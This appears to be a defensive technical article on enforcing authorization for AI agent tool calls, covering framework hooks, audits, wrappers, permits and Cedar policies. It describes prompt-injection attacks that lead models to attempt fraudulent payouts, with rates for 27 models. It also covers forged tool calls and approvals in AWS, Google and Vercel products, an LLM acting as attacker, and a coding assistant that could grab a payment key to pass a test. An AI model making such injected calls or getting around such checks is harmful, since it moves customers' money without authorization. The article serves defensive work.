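| OpenAI Agents SDK, tool guardrail | Function tools that carry it; local MCP tools if configured | Hosted tools, hosted MCP tools, built-in computer, shell and patch tools, handoffs | Depends on the guardrail's code |
| Claude Agent SDK, `PreToolUse` hook | All tools, or those whose names match | Tools outside the matcher | Timeout blocks; a crash passes the call on unless the developer sets it to block |
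| LangChain, review middleware | Tools named in `interruptOn` | All other tools; calls that `when` exempts | In per-call mode, an invalid review answer raises an error and the call stays pending |
| LangChain, `wrapToolCall` | Each tool call the agent makes | Code that runs outside the agent | Depends on the middleware's code |
| Google ADK, `before_tool_callback` | Tools that one agent's model requests | Tools of agents without the callback | Any final value except None skips the tool |
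| Google ADK, plugin | All agents and tools under one runner | Agents and tools under other runners | An exception reaches the application as an error |

*What each hook covers, according to the vendors' documentation and, for local MCP tools and error behavior in OpenAI's SDK, Arcjet.*

### No check on argument values by default

All of these hooks are empty until a developer adds code to them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines what happens if nobody does. Its June 2026 audit of the public source code of three products looked at whether, after the model emits a tool call, a deterministic check that fails closed examines the actual argument values before the tool takes effect.

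To make the audit repeatable, Mellafe Zuvic pinned exact versions: LangChain at commit 00ad96c and its companion library LangGraph at bdb323e, LlamaIndex 0.14.23 at 520aa4e, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit at 0b4961f and f54c9e6. All three products let the developer limit which tools the agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a tool call are authorized.

LangChain and LangGraph look up a tool by name, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't stop it. LlamaIndex works much the same way. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit matters most because it moves money. Developers can restrict its actions and the scope of the API key, and within those limits it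 forwards the amount, currency and customer the model supplied. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may apply further checks.

Checking the form of an argument is a weak security check. A schema can require the amount to be a number and the account to be a string, but an attacker's account number is also a string. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with real LangChain tools connected to a mock merchant system. The test used a fixed tool call in place of a manipulated model's output. LangChain's normal dispatch executed the call, which changed the merchant's payout account to one the merchant had never approved.

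Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a companion test of how often 27 real models attempted such a call when planted text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models, of the sort that companies might use for high-volume work, attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the fifteen flagship models. These figures count attempts inside a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the averages have no confidence intervals. Some models did far better than average, and one flagship made no attempts, but a shop that picks a cheap model for its support chat shouldn't assume that the model will refuse.

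### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control, called ScopeGate, that sits between the model and the tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. In outline:

```
def decide(tool, args, context, policy):
    if tool not in policy:
        return "deny: scope"
    rule = policy[tool]
    for name, permitted in rule.allowed_args:
        if args[name] not in permitted:
            return "deny: authorization"
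    if rule.money:
        amount = args[rule.amount_field]
        if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
            return "deny: money"
    if rule.needs_key and not context.idempotency_key:
        return "deny: idempotency"
    return "allow"
```

The first stage denies any tool that the policy doesn't mention. The second compares sensitive arguments, such as a payout account, with a list of permitted values. The third requires the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling. The fourth requires an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a system recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The application, not the model, must supply this key. The fifth stage, the default, allows only calls that pass every test and treats an error at any point as a denial.

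The policy must come from data that the operator controls, and it must not change during a conversation. If the model could add an account to the permitted list, the planted text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

For the online shop, the first stage would be the most useful. `bulk_refund` would fail on its first call because nobody had put it in the policy, and its author would notice immediately. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default applied to new tools. But the author would then write a policy entry, and the gap would return if that entry didn't mark `bulk_refund` as a money tool, because ScopeGate wouldn't check the amounts. If the entry did mark it, the list of refunds would fail the amount check, which accepts only a single number, and the author would have to redesign the tool or extend ScopeGate.

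The published algorithm also can't express one of the shop's two original rules, that a refund must go to the customer who placed the order, because this rule relates one argument to another and the algorithm only compares each argument with a fixed set of values. The shop could come close by loading the signed-in customer's cards as the permitted set when the conversation starts, but a refund could then go to a card the customer had used for a different order. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so it doesn't limit the total across calls.

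Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls that it should refuse, including calls with misspelled tool names, look-alike characters, values of the wrong type, odd amounts and missing keys. It allowed none of them. The same tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which denied a refund if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Any greater-than comparison with the special numeric value NaN ("not a number") is false, so the prototype allowed a refund with an amount of NaN. The repaired version checks whether the amount is within the allowed range. Programmers often treat the two checks as equivalent, but the range check is false for NaN, so the repaired version refuses the call.

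In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied all of them. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless and went through. ScopeGate also denied all 10 unauthorized payouts in a trial with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, and allowed all 10 legitimate calls from two other models.

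These samples are small. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent, which they were not, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The corresponding limit on wrong denials of legitimate calls is about 26%. The same person also wrote the control, the test cases and the benchmark, and Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as evidence about this suite and this attacker only. Because the control is a short deterministic function, a defender can learn more from reading the code than from the percentages. ScopeGate's guarantee also depends on every protected operation in an application going through that function. This is the larger uncertainty, and the tests couldn't resolve it for anyone else's application.

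### Whose job is the check?

Framework developers can reasonably reply to this audit that authorization was never their job. LangChain's developers can't know that the shop limits refunds to 100 dollars or who placed an order. OpenAI explicitly tells developers to add review and enforcement to their own harness. Mellafe Zuvic reports no vulnerabilities in the products, and accepts that they behave as documented and that the integrator (the company that builds on the framework) is responsible for the checks.

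The reply is right about the rules but less convincing about the default. A framework can refuse any tool that has no policy, as ScopeGate's first stage does, without containing a rule about refund limits. The Claude Agent SDK already does something similar. In its default mode, it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or a callback approves it. That doesn't authorize amounts either, since an allow rule for `issue_refund` covers a refund of any size, but somebody had to make a decision about the tool. The drawback is that most tools in a prototype are harmless, and developers who get a denial for every new tool may switch to `bypassPermissions`.

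### Tool calls that no model made

The tool calls discussed so far came from a model, even if an attacker influenced it, but attackers can sometimes submit tool calls directly. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak. Products from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data formatted as a tool call, or as an approval for one, without verifying where it came from (The Hacker News, 2026). In several cases the model never ran, so system prompts, content filters and guardrails on the model's output had no effect. An attacker could do only what the agent's tools could do.

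The managed harness in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, didn't verify that a tool call in the latest message had come from the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) states that an authenticated user could therefore run the harness's configured tools without the model's involvement. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. AWS now rejects caller-supplied tool calls in that message before they reach the agent's loop. It completed the fix by July 31, and customers don't have to do anything.

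Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer mark a sensitive tool as needing a person's confirmation before it runs. In versions before 2.5.0, the code that processed confirmations didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it required confirmation, or that its name and arguments matched the original call. Someone who could insert or alter events in the agent's session history could therefore forge an approval. The flaw, CVE-2026-18236, has a severity score of 9.3. It clearly violates the path condition, because the software had an approval but not necessarily for the same operation with the same arguments. Google's fix adds the three missing checks.

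Version 2.5.0, released on July 16, also fixes a related flaw in ADK's resumable mode, which accepted tool calls written by the user as if the model had made them. ADK now rejects those calls. The CVE doesn't cover this flaw because, according to Ingber and Ivgi, resumable mode is off by default.

**Vercel.** Two packages connect Vercel's AI SDK to coding agents that run in a sandbox, but some of the agents' tools run on the host machine. A relay passes tool requests between the two. The relay trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, but that doesn't prove which program is running. An attack required Linux, an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code already inside the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency. Vercel removed the path test, and the relay now accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, one-time authorization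 for a tool call that the model was seen to make. Version 1.0.29 of the Codex package fixes CVE-2026-64650, and version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package fixes CVE-2026-64651. Both flaws have a severity score of 6.3. The public CVE records contain errors about the packages and versions, so The Hacker News relied on Vercel's advisories.

A month earlier, Vercel had fixed a similar weakness that let a client forge the approval for a paused tool call. Its SDK can now sign approvals with a secret key, but developers have to turn this on. Google's Tool Call Integrity plugin similarly signs each tool call in the session history and runs a tool only if the signature is valid. Developers must add the plugin themselves, and Google notes that it doesn't check tools that run as steps in a workflow.

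The advisories don't report whether anyone used these flaws against a live system. A check inside the tool would have applied however the call arrived, because a forged call to `issue_refund` still runs `issue_refund`, including its refund limit. That limit is needed even when a call's origin is verified, because a model that has read an attacker's email can produce a genuine call for a fraudulent refund.

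AWS treated a closely related shortcut in the Python code of Strands Agents differently. If the latest message contains a tool call, the agent runs the tool without calling the model. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness is built on Strands. The Hacker News found that the shortcut was still in the code on August 5. A change proposed in April would have removed it, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it.

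According to the two researchers, AWS told them that this is the customer's job under its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and the companies that use its products. AWS also added a documentation page explaining the behavior, where it tells developers to build the message history from their own application's data. There is some logic to treating the managed service and the library differently. In the managed service, AWS receives the request and knows it came from outside. A library receives a list of messages from the surrounding program and has no way to determine whether a stranger wrote them, and in many Strands applications strangers never can.

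But the same code also has a narrower path for resuming after an interruption, which restores a tool call that the agent itself had stored. So at least in that case the library can tell its own saved call from one that merely appears in the history, and it isn't clear why it also needs the broader shortcut. For now, an application that accepts conversation history from a user's browser has to discard any tool calls in it, or rebuild the history from its own records, before passing it to Strands.

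## Can one shared wrapper cover every tool?

A check inside a tool runs no matter how the tool is called, but developers have to add it to every tool. The usual remedy is a shared wrapper, one function that performs protected operations for the whole application and runs the check before each one. The fourth edition of OWASP's security verification standard requires a single access control mechanism, partly to avoid copied checks and insecure alternative paths. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends application-wide configuration over a check on each method. How much a wrapper covers depends mainly on what else in the application can reach the protected operations.

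### A wrapper for the shop

For the online shop, the wrapper might look like this:

```
def run_protected(op, raw_args, context):
    actor = context.signed_in_user
    args = freeze(SCHEMAS[op].validate(raw_args))
    decision = decide(actor, op, args)
    log_decision(actor, op, args, decision)
    if decision != "allow":
        return "denied"
    try:
        result = OPERATIONS[op](args)
    except Exception:
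        log_result(actor, op, "unknown")
        raise
    log_result(actor, op, result)
    return result
```

The actor comes from the session that the application set up, because the model could name any customer. Validation rejects arguments that the schema doesn't list. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) goes further and requires the policy to classify every field of a protected call, so the gate refuses any call with an unclassified field. That rule would have blocked the proxy argument in the Strands web tool until somebody classified it.

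`freeze` makes a copy that later code can't change, and `decide` applies the shop's existing refund rules. If `decide` raises an error or times out, the wrapper stops before the operation, so it fails closed. The wrapper logs the decision before it runs the operation, which leaves a record even if the process crashes during the payment. It logs an error from the operation as "unknown", not "failed", because a timeout can occur after the provider has paid.

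`issue_refund` now needs only one line, a call to `run_protected`. But `bulk_refund` still calls `payments.refund` directly in a loop, so it pays any amount to anyone. Safari MCP's first wrapper had the same weakness, since other tools could reach the browser without it.

### What happens when a developer forgets

Teams can attach a wrapper in at least four ways, and these differ most in what happens after an omission.

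The simplest shared wrapper is a decorator, a line placed above a function to wrap that function in other code. GitHub's *Agent Safety*, a set of guidelines for writing agent code, shows a search function with the line `@govern(policy)` as the good example and the same function without it as the bad one. Both versions run, so a developer who forgets the line gets a tool that works but is unprotected.

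A second design puts the check in the dispatcher, the part of the harness that finds a tool by name and runs it. As in ScopeGate, the dispatcher refuses any tool without a registered policy. *KAIJU* (2026) extends this to planning by hiding tools that are missing from the policy from the planner, and the scheduler rejects any calls to them that still appear. `bulk_refund` would not run until someone registered a policy for it. After that, its code could call the payment client any number of times, and the shop's nightly job doesn't go through the dispatcher.

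In the third design, only the wrapper holds the payment client and its credential, so `bulk_refund` has no client to call. If the tool's author creates a new client, the provider rejects its requests because they lack the credential.

The fourth design changes the protected operation itself so that it demands a one-time permit:

```
permit = authorize(actor, "refund", args)
payments.refund(actor, args, permit)
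```

`authorize` decides whether to allow the operation and signs a permit only if it is allowed. `payments.refund` checks that the permit matches the actor, operation and arguments, and that it has not expired or been used. It then marks the permit as used and issues the refund. Vercel's repaired relay uses a similar one-time authorization.

| Design | If the developer forgets the check | What can still get around it |
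|---|---|---|
| Decorator on each tool | The tool runs unprotected | Any function without the decorator |
| Dispatcher that refuses unregistered tools | The tool doesn't run | Jobs, scripts and registered tools that call the client directly |
| Wrapper that alone holds the client and credential | The payment fails | Code that gets hold of the credential |
| Operation that demands a permit | The payment fails | Another interface to the same operation that needs no permit |

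With the last two designs, a developer who forgets the wrapper can find out in testing. The test of `bulk_refund` with three small refunds passes with the original payment client but fails on the first refund with either of these designs, and the easiest way to make it pass is to call the wrapper. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) makes the same comparison for a gate outside the agent framework. If tools go through the gate only by convention, a forgotten wrapper "fails open". If the operating system lets the tool's process connect only to the gate, a tool without the wrapper can't reach the outside world, and the feature breaks the first time anyone runs it.

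Neither design fully prevents bypasses inside a single program. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) acknowledge in *Agenra* that their boundary within a Python process "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". In the shop, any module could import the wrapper's private client or read the key from the environment. Doing so takes a deliberate act, so the design still protects well against forgotten checks, but less well against a coding assistant that finds the key while trying to make a failing test pass. A separate service can hold the credential instead, though this adds some complexity.

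A permit also needs a verifier that nobody can bypass. A payment provider is unlikely to recognize permits that a shop invented, so the shop has to verify them in its own code just before the request, and nothing else may hold the provider's key. The fourth design therefore usually includes the third. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds that verifying the permit, marking it as used and carrying out the irreversible action should happen in one trusted transaction, or else the recipient itself should redeem the permit. If these are separate steps, two simultaneous requests might both pass verification before the permit is marked as used.

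### CONTINUITY: a test of permits

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested permits as part of a larger system. Each permit includes the user, agent, task, policy version, expiry time and a digest (a short fingerprint of the exact action). Immediately before acting, the component that performs the action compares the permit with the actual caller and call. It also checks that the policy is still current, the permission has not been revoked and the permit has not been used.

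The test suite covered 32 kinds of fault, such as a changed recipient, a replayed permit or a widened delegation. Zheng and Yang tried each in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variants per setting, for a total of 2,560 attacks. They assumed that the attacker already controlled what the model proposed. CONTINUITY let none of the attacks cause a harmful effect. It also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision.

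Partial versions did much worse:

| Configuration | Attacks that caused a harmful effect |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 100% |
| Policy check at a gateway | 96.9% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway policy, source checks and permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The 81.3% is possible even with a permit that matches the final action exactly, because the action can change after the policy approves it and before the system issues the permit. Suppose the policy approves a payment to a merchant's alias, and a later component replaces the alias with an attacker's account. A permit issued after that matches the attacker's account. A permit is useful only if it covers the action that the policy approved, so the shop should finish all conversions before calling `authorize`.

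Zheng and Yang also included a route that deliberately avoids the permit check. When they switched off the requirement that every route pass through the check, the effect happened at once, even though every signature and permit on the normal route still worked. Across the suite, this change reopened 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. Only two other omissions reopened as many: dropping the record of where each value came from and the rules on what each component may change.

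The zero is good evidence that the code does what its designers intended in cases they thought of, but little evidence of how it would handle attacks in the field. The tests used no language model and simulated the effects in memory, and the 20 variants of each fault differ only in names and values. The scores of the partial versions also depend on which faults Zheng and Yang chose. The median overhead was about 7 milliseconds, measured without network or durable storage.

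A second, smaller test of single-use tokens appears in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), where the program that runs the tools rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token. That test ran in one process. A system with several servers also needs them to share the record of used tokens, or one server could accept a token that another has already accepted.

### An interception layer for 14 frameworks

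Teams that can't rewrite their tools may prefer to attach a check from outside. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that does this for 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. In Python, the developer adds an import and one call, `agentguard.auto()`, which modifies the installed model libraries while the program runs. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server and waits for a decision to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

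The server extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including deeply nested ones, and compares it with 22 patterns for known dangers such as SQL injection. It then applies any policies that the team has written. It blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues assembled from documented techniques. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and all six were database queries with an OR condition. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks mostly belong to the categories that the patterns describe, so this result doesn't show how the server would handle new ones.

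For missing checks, where AEGIS intercepts calls matters more than which patterns it looks for. It would intercept the model's calls to `bulk_refund` even if the tool's author had never heard of AEGIS, which no decorator can do. But calls rated low or medium risk go through unless a policy forbids them, so a 5,000-dollar refund that doesn't resemble an injection attack could pass. A policy could cap each amount in the list, but it couldn't establish who placed the order because these policies examine only the call's arguments.

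Yuan and colleagues also exclude attacks that bypass the modified library, including direct tool or API calls. The shop's nightly job bypasses the library in this way. The layer would probably also have missed the CoreBreak attacks in which the model never ran, because there was no model response to intercept. Its slogan, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", is true, at most, for calls that arrive in a response from a library it has modified.

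A claim of full coverage needs to be backed by a list of routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts tool checks in the kernel of an experimental operating system, first reported that all 123 routes from agent to system were checked. A rebuilt test found 59 routes, of which 43 passed through a check, and the paper withdrew the earlier claim. Six known gaps were in the system-call interface, which is not one of the two interfaces for which the paper still claims complete mediation.

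### Batches and parallel calls

In a batch, one tool call has many effects. The repaired `bulk_refund` should call `run_protected` once for each refund, so that the limit and the recipient rule apply to every item. The shop also needs a limit on the total, because rules for single refunds do not provide one. Before each payment, the wrapper has to check and reduce the remaining budget in one step, or two batches running at the same time could spend the same money. Santos-Grueiro treats the decision to repeat, schedule or batch an action as a separate matter of authorization, and says that text an attacker could have written must not determine it, even if each single action is acceptable.

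Counted permissions can also go wrong when one of them is widened. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, a task may delete object B once and object A once, with the permissions listed in that order. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and a later attempt to delete B fails. Worse, the agent can delete A twice, once under each permission.

Parallel calls raise a different problem, because a framework that pauses one action for approval may still run another that the model requested in the same turn. Khan found this in all five of the tested frameworks that offer approval before execution, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In live tests on LangGraph with real models, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). After Khan routed every action through a shared external gate, this happened in none of another 1,200.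 The tasks made parallel requests likely, and on a more natural set of customer service tasks the models usually made their changes one at a time, so 18% isn't a rate to expect in production. The gate is still useful because each action waits for its own decision, however the framework handles the others.

Khan's wrapper took 22 lines of Python and no changes to the frameworks' source code. Khan says the main work in a production system is finding every tool that needs the wrapper.

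### Retries and delayed jobs

If the payment provider doesn't respond, the wrapper can't determine whether the money moved. Frameworks can also repeat an action automatically. LangGraph resumes a paused step from its beginning, and Khan confirmed that a payment made before the pause then happens twice. The second call may pass every rule because the only thing wrong with it is that the payment has already been made.

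The remedy is an idempotency key that stays the same across attempts. Khan compares three sources for the key. The developer can name the action, for example `refund:` followed by the order number. The wrapper can compute a digest of the arguments, or it can reuse the framework's identifier for the call. Reusing the identifier is convenient but fails if the framework issues a new one on each attempt. A key chosen by the developer is the easiest to reason about, though the shop would need a more specific one to allow two partial refunds on the same order.

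Systems differ in how they treat the second attempt. CONTINUITY returns the outcome of the first. Agenra uses up the permission before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so another attempt needs new permission. This is safer for refunds, but a customer whose refund actually failed may have to wait for someone to investigate.

Delayed jobs lengthen the time between the check and the action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this time-of-check to time-of-use problem in agents generally. Safari MCP's batch tool also had it. The paper's defenses were better prompts, monitoring, and fusing some tools so that check and use happened together. Combined, they cut the share of executed runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field.

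In the shop, a queued job should store who asked for the refund, and `run_protected` should make a new decision when the job runs, based on that person's current rights. If the job used its own service account, the check would test that account's rights instead of the requester's. The wrapper should also refuse jobs from a cancelled run. Khan found that some tools keep working in a background thread after the caller has received confirmation of the cancellation, and the external gate blocked their late actions.

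### Sub-agents and altered arguments

When one agent hands work to another, the second may have its own account with broader rights. GitHub advises that an inner agent should never have more permissions than the agent that called it, and that the stricter of the two policies should apply. In the shop's wrapper, the harness therefore passes `context` along with the handoff. The first agent must not just write "on behalf of customer 4711" in a message, because an attacker could write the same text. CONTINUITY enforces the same idea with signed grants, which ordinary steps can narrow but not widen.

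Arguments can change between the approval and the payment, for example if a later line of code adds shipping costs. `freeze` prevents this inside the wrapper. If a person approves the call, the approval should cover a digest of the whole call, as in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), so that changing any argument voids it. Shivakumar and colleagues use a stricter rule, in which an approval covers only the specific result that was approved. If the agent recomputes a report and gets exactly the same text, the old approval doesn't carry over. For most shops the digest is probably enough.

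### Shell and code-execution tools

A wrapper around named operations works badly if the agent also has a general-purpose tool such as a shell. Zheng and Yang point out that email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a remote agent can all send the same data out, so checks have to cover the effect, not the tool's name. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor at the dispatcher can check only the actions an agent declares. For a shell tool, the declared action is only "run this command".

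The wrapper could try to interpret the command. Santos-Grueiro's approach treats shell commands, SQL and file contents as having effects of their own, and refuses them unless a validator limits what they can do. Writing such a validator is realistic for a few fixed commands, such as restarting a named service, but much harder for arbitrary scripts. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead checks the system calls a tool makes while it runs, so it can block one harmful step inside an approved command and let the rest continue. A language model decides the cases that AgentBouncer's prepared profile doesn't cover.

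The credential design is a simpler defense for the shop. If the shell runs in a separate process without the payment key, and can't read the wrapper's memory or configuration, its scripts can contact the provider but can't authenticate. This protects only operations that need a credential. Deleting local files doesn't need one, so the shop would have to restrict the shell's file access separately.

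### One wrapper or many checks?

A common objection is that a shared wrapper is a single point of failure. A bug in it affects every tool, and if the wrapper stops, every protected operation stops too. For example, ScopeGate's prototype accepted NaN as an amount, and an early version of Khan's gate could release the same held action twice.

In the earlier example, 40 call sites each had a 2% chance of lacking a check, so 0.8 sites were unprotected on average. One shared wrapper with a 2% chance of a disabling bug gives the same average, but the bug would leave all 40 sites unprotected at once. Sharing the code therefore doesn't reduce the average exposure by itself. It helps because a team can examine one short function far more thoroughly than 40 scattered checks, and can repair it in one place.

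Khan's gate shows how thorough that examination can be. Random testing found the double release. Khan then used a program to explore about 75 million states of a model of the gate's logic, and compared the model with the real code over 12 million random operations. Repeating this work for each of 40 tools would be impractical. A decorator provides only part of the benefit, because a bug in the shared function affects every tool that uses it, and developers can still forget to add the decorator to any of the 40 tools.

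A gate outage is easier to accept for refunds than for urgent work. When Khan killed the gate mid-session, the next action didn't run, and after a restart the gate still recognized an action it had released earlier. Customers would have waited for their refunds, but nobody would have been paid twice. In normal operation, the gate added about a millisecond to each change and refused none of 20 legitimate changes, a small sample.

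OWASP recommends application-wide checks but also warns against relying on any single control. A shop can follow both pieces of advice by adding a second control of a different kind. Forty copies of the refund rule would probably repeat any mistake in the original. A daily refund limit at the payment provider, if the provider offers one, doesn't depend on the shop's code and would have capped the losses from `bulk_refund` even without a wrapper.

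## What does a central policy fix, and what does it leave to the code?

The shop's wrapper calls `decide`, a function that applies refund rules written as ordinary code in the same program. Many companies move such rules into a central policy, which is a set of files with one owner, a version history and a review for each change. A shared decision service evaluates the policy for every application that sends it a request. The wrapper stays in the application, requests a decision from the service and acts on it.

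### The refund rule as a policy

Two common languages for these rules are Cedar, which is open source and used in AWS's own services, and Rego, which the Open Policy Agent (OPA) engine uses. AWS's *Best practices* suggests using an existing engine for either language. CNOE, an open-source project, rates Cedar as 42 to 60 times faster than Rego but notes that Cedar lacks OPA's standard interfaces for managing policies and data.

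The shop's refund rules fit in one Cedar statement:

```
permit (
  principal is Shop::Customer,
  action == Shop::Action::"refund",
  resource is Shop::Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
  context.recipient == principal &&
  context.cents <= 10000
};
```

The principal is the signed-in user, the resource is the order, and the context holds the other facts about the request. The first two conditions require the refund to go to the customer who placed the order. The third limits the refund to 100 dollars, written in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers.

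Suppose Ana reports that the lamp in order 1182 arrived broken, and the model calls `issue_refund` for 80 dollars. The wrapper takes Ana's identity from the session, looks up the order in the shop's database, and sends both to the decision service, along with the recipient (Ana) and the amount (8,000 cents). All three conditions are true and no other rule forbids the refund, so the service returns `allow` and the wrapper pays Ana.

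Suppose text planted in an email leads the model to name Ben as the recipient. The second condition is false, so the permit doesn't apply. No other permit applies either, and Cedar denies any request that no permit covers, so the shop doesn't need a rule about Ben. The shop could also stop all refunds during an incident with a single `forbid` rule, because a forbid overrides every permit. AWS publishes a rule of this kind for a refund tool.

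OWASP also says the model should not make these decisions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements at three levels, and OWASP advises most production systems to meet at least Level 2. In the April 2026 text of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a Level 2 requirement calls for access decisions to be made by application logic or a policy engine, "never by the AI model itself". Model output such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not override a check. The chapter also requires the system to make a fresh decision on every call and to deny the call if either the agent's own permissions or the user's delegated rights are insufficient. The refund policy above tests only the customer's side, so the shop would have to add a condition on the agent.

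### What a single copy repairs

Suppose the shop has a chat agent in TypeScript, a nightly job in Python and an administrator's tool in Go, each with its own copy of the refund limit. Lowering the limit from 100 dollars to 50 takes three edits and three releases, and if one team forgets, its program keeps refunding up to 100. The copies can also differ from the start.

With a central policy, the shop changes one number. Precinct's *OPA*, the documentation of a gateway project, points out that developers can review and test rules like other code and change them without a restart. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* addresses the language problem with a single decision engine in Rust, which programs in Python, Node.js and .NET can also call.

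A mistake in the policy also affects every program at once. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but its policy requires the amount to be below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly 500 dollars. That error is on the safe side but easy to miss in review. AWS can also generate Cedar from plain English. This seems compatible with OWASP's requirement as long as a person reviews the result, since the model drafts the rule and the engine still decides each call.

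### Policy coverage and enforcement coverage

The refund policy has no effect on the original `bulk_refund` because that function calls the payment client without requesting a policy decision. It helps to measure policy coverage and enforcement coverage separately. Policy coverage is the share of actions that the policy has a rule for. Enforcement coverage is the share of routes to protected operations on which the code requests a decision and obeys it.

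| | The code requests a decision | The code doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has a rule | The rule applies | The action runs unchecked |
| The policy has no rule | The service denies by default, and the feature visibly fails | The action runs unchecked |

Adding rules changes nothing in the right-hand column. It is also much easier to measure how many tools have rules than how many call the decision service, because the rules are in one place while the calls are spread across every program. A company could have a reviewed rule for each of its 40 tools and still not know how many of those tools call the decision service.

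The vendors mostly acknowledge this. AWS's *Best practices* tells developers to begin by finding where in their application enforcement can go, and Microsoft's engine returns a verdict "that the host enforces". But in promoting its agent policy service, AWS says that moving controls out of the agent's code eliminates the need for custom security implementation. That claim is too strong for an application like the shop, where a nightly job also issues refunds.

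### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS's AgentCore Policy evaluates rules at a gateway between agents and their tools, so a tool behind the gateway needs no wrapper of its own for these rules to apply. AWS states that a policy engine with no policies denies everything. As with ScopeGate, a new tool therefore doesn't run until somebody writes a policy that permits it.

One broad permit can undo this. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial, starts with a baseline rule that lets every authenticated user call any tool on the gateway, then forbids one tool that policyholders shouldn't use. Under that baseline, every authenticated user can also call any tool added later, unless another rule forbids it. It is safer to permit each tool by name.

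The gateway also has access to less information than the shop's wrapper. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, conditions can refer to claims in the user's login token, the tool's arguments and runtime context such as the time of day. These are enough to enforce the 100-dollar limit but not the recipient rule, because the name of the customer who placed the order is in the shop's database.

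### Log-only mode

A new rule can block legitimate work, so AWS lets customers try it on live traffic first. In log-only mode, AWS evaluates the policy against each request and records the result, but the result doesn't affect the decision. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two such settings. Customers can set a single policy to `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, and they can set the whole engine to `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY` when they attach it to a gateway.

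The engine's mode takes precedence over the policy's. If the engine is in log-only mode, the gateway lets through calls that the engine decides to deny, even when the policy's own mode is active. An administrator who lists the policies could easily miss this, because the list shows each policy's mode but not the engine's, which is set in the gateway's configuration. The list also has a separate `status` field, and in AWS's sample output a log-only policy has the status `ACTIVE`. To confirm that a refund limit is in force, someone has to check both the policy's enforcement mode and the engine's mode in the gateway's configuration.

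Switching a single forbid policy to log-only stops it from blocking, so calls it used to deny may go through. If a permit policy is switched instead, the calls it used to allow fail unless another permit covers them.

AWS's main signal for when to activate a policy is the number of decision flips, which are requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. A sustained zero means activating the policy won't block current traffic. It doesn't show that the rule works, because a forbid rule that names the wrong tool also produces zero flips, as does a correct rule for a tool that bypasses the gateway. AWS also tests each log-only policy against only the active policies, so the count can miss the effect of activating two together. Suppose the shop drafts a permit for a new refund tool and a forbid for refunds over 100 dollars. The forbid has no flips because the engine already denies every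 call to that tool, but it starts blocking large refunds once both policies are active.

### The AWS maturity levels

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* ranks companies' controls in five levels:

| Level | How tool calls are controlled |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | The agent has blanket access to tools, and its own reasoning decides which to use |
| 2. Emerging | Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions; a shared list documents the tools, but enforcement depends on reviewers |
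| 3. Defined | Tool traffic goes through AgentCore Gateway, and a versioned registry records each tool's permissions |
| 4. Proactive | Cedar policies at the gateway deny by default and check identity and arguments; people approve high-risk changes |
| 5. Optimized | Red-team exercises and automated drift detection test the controls continuously, and expired tools are removed automatically |

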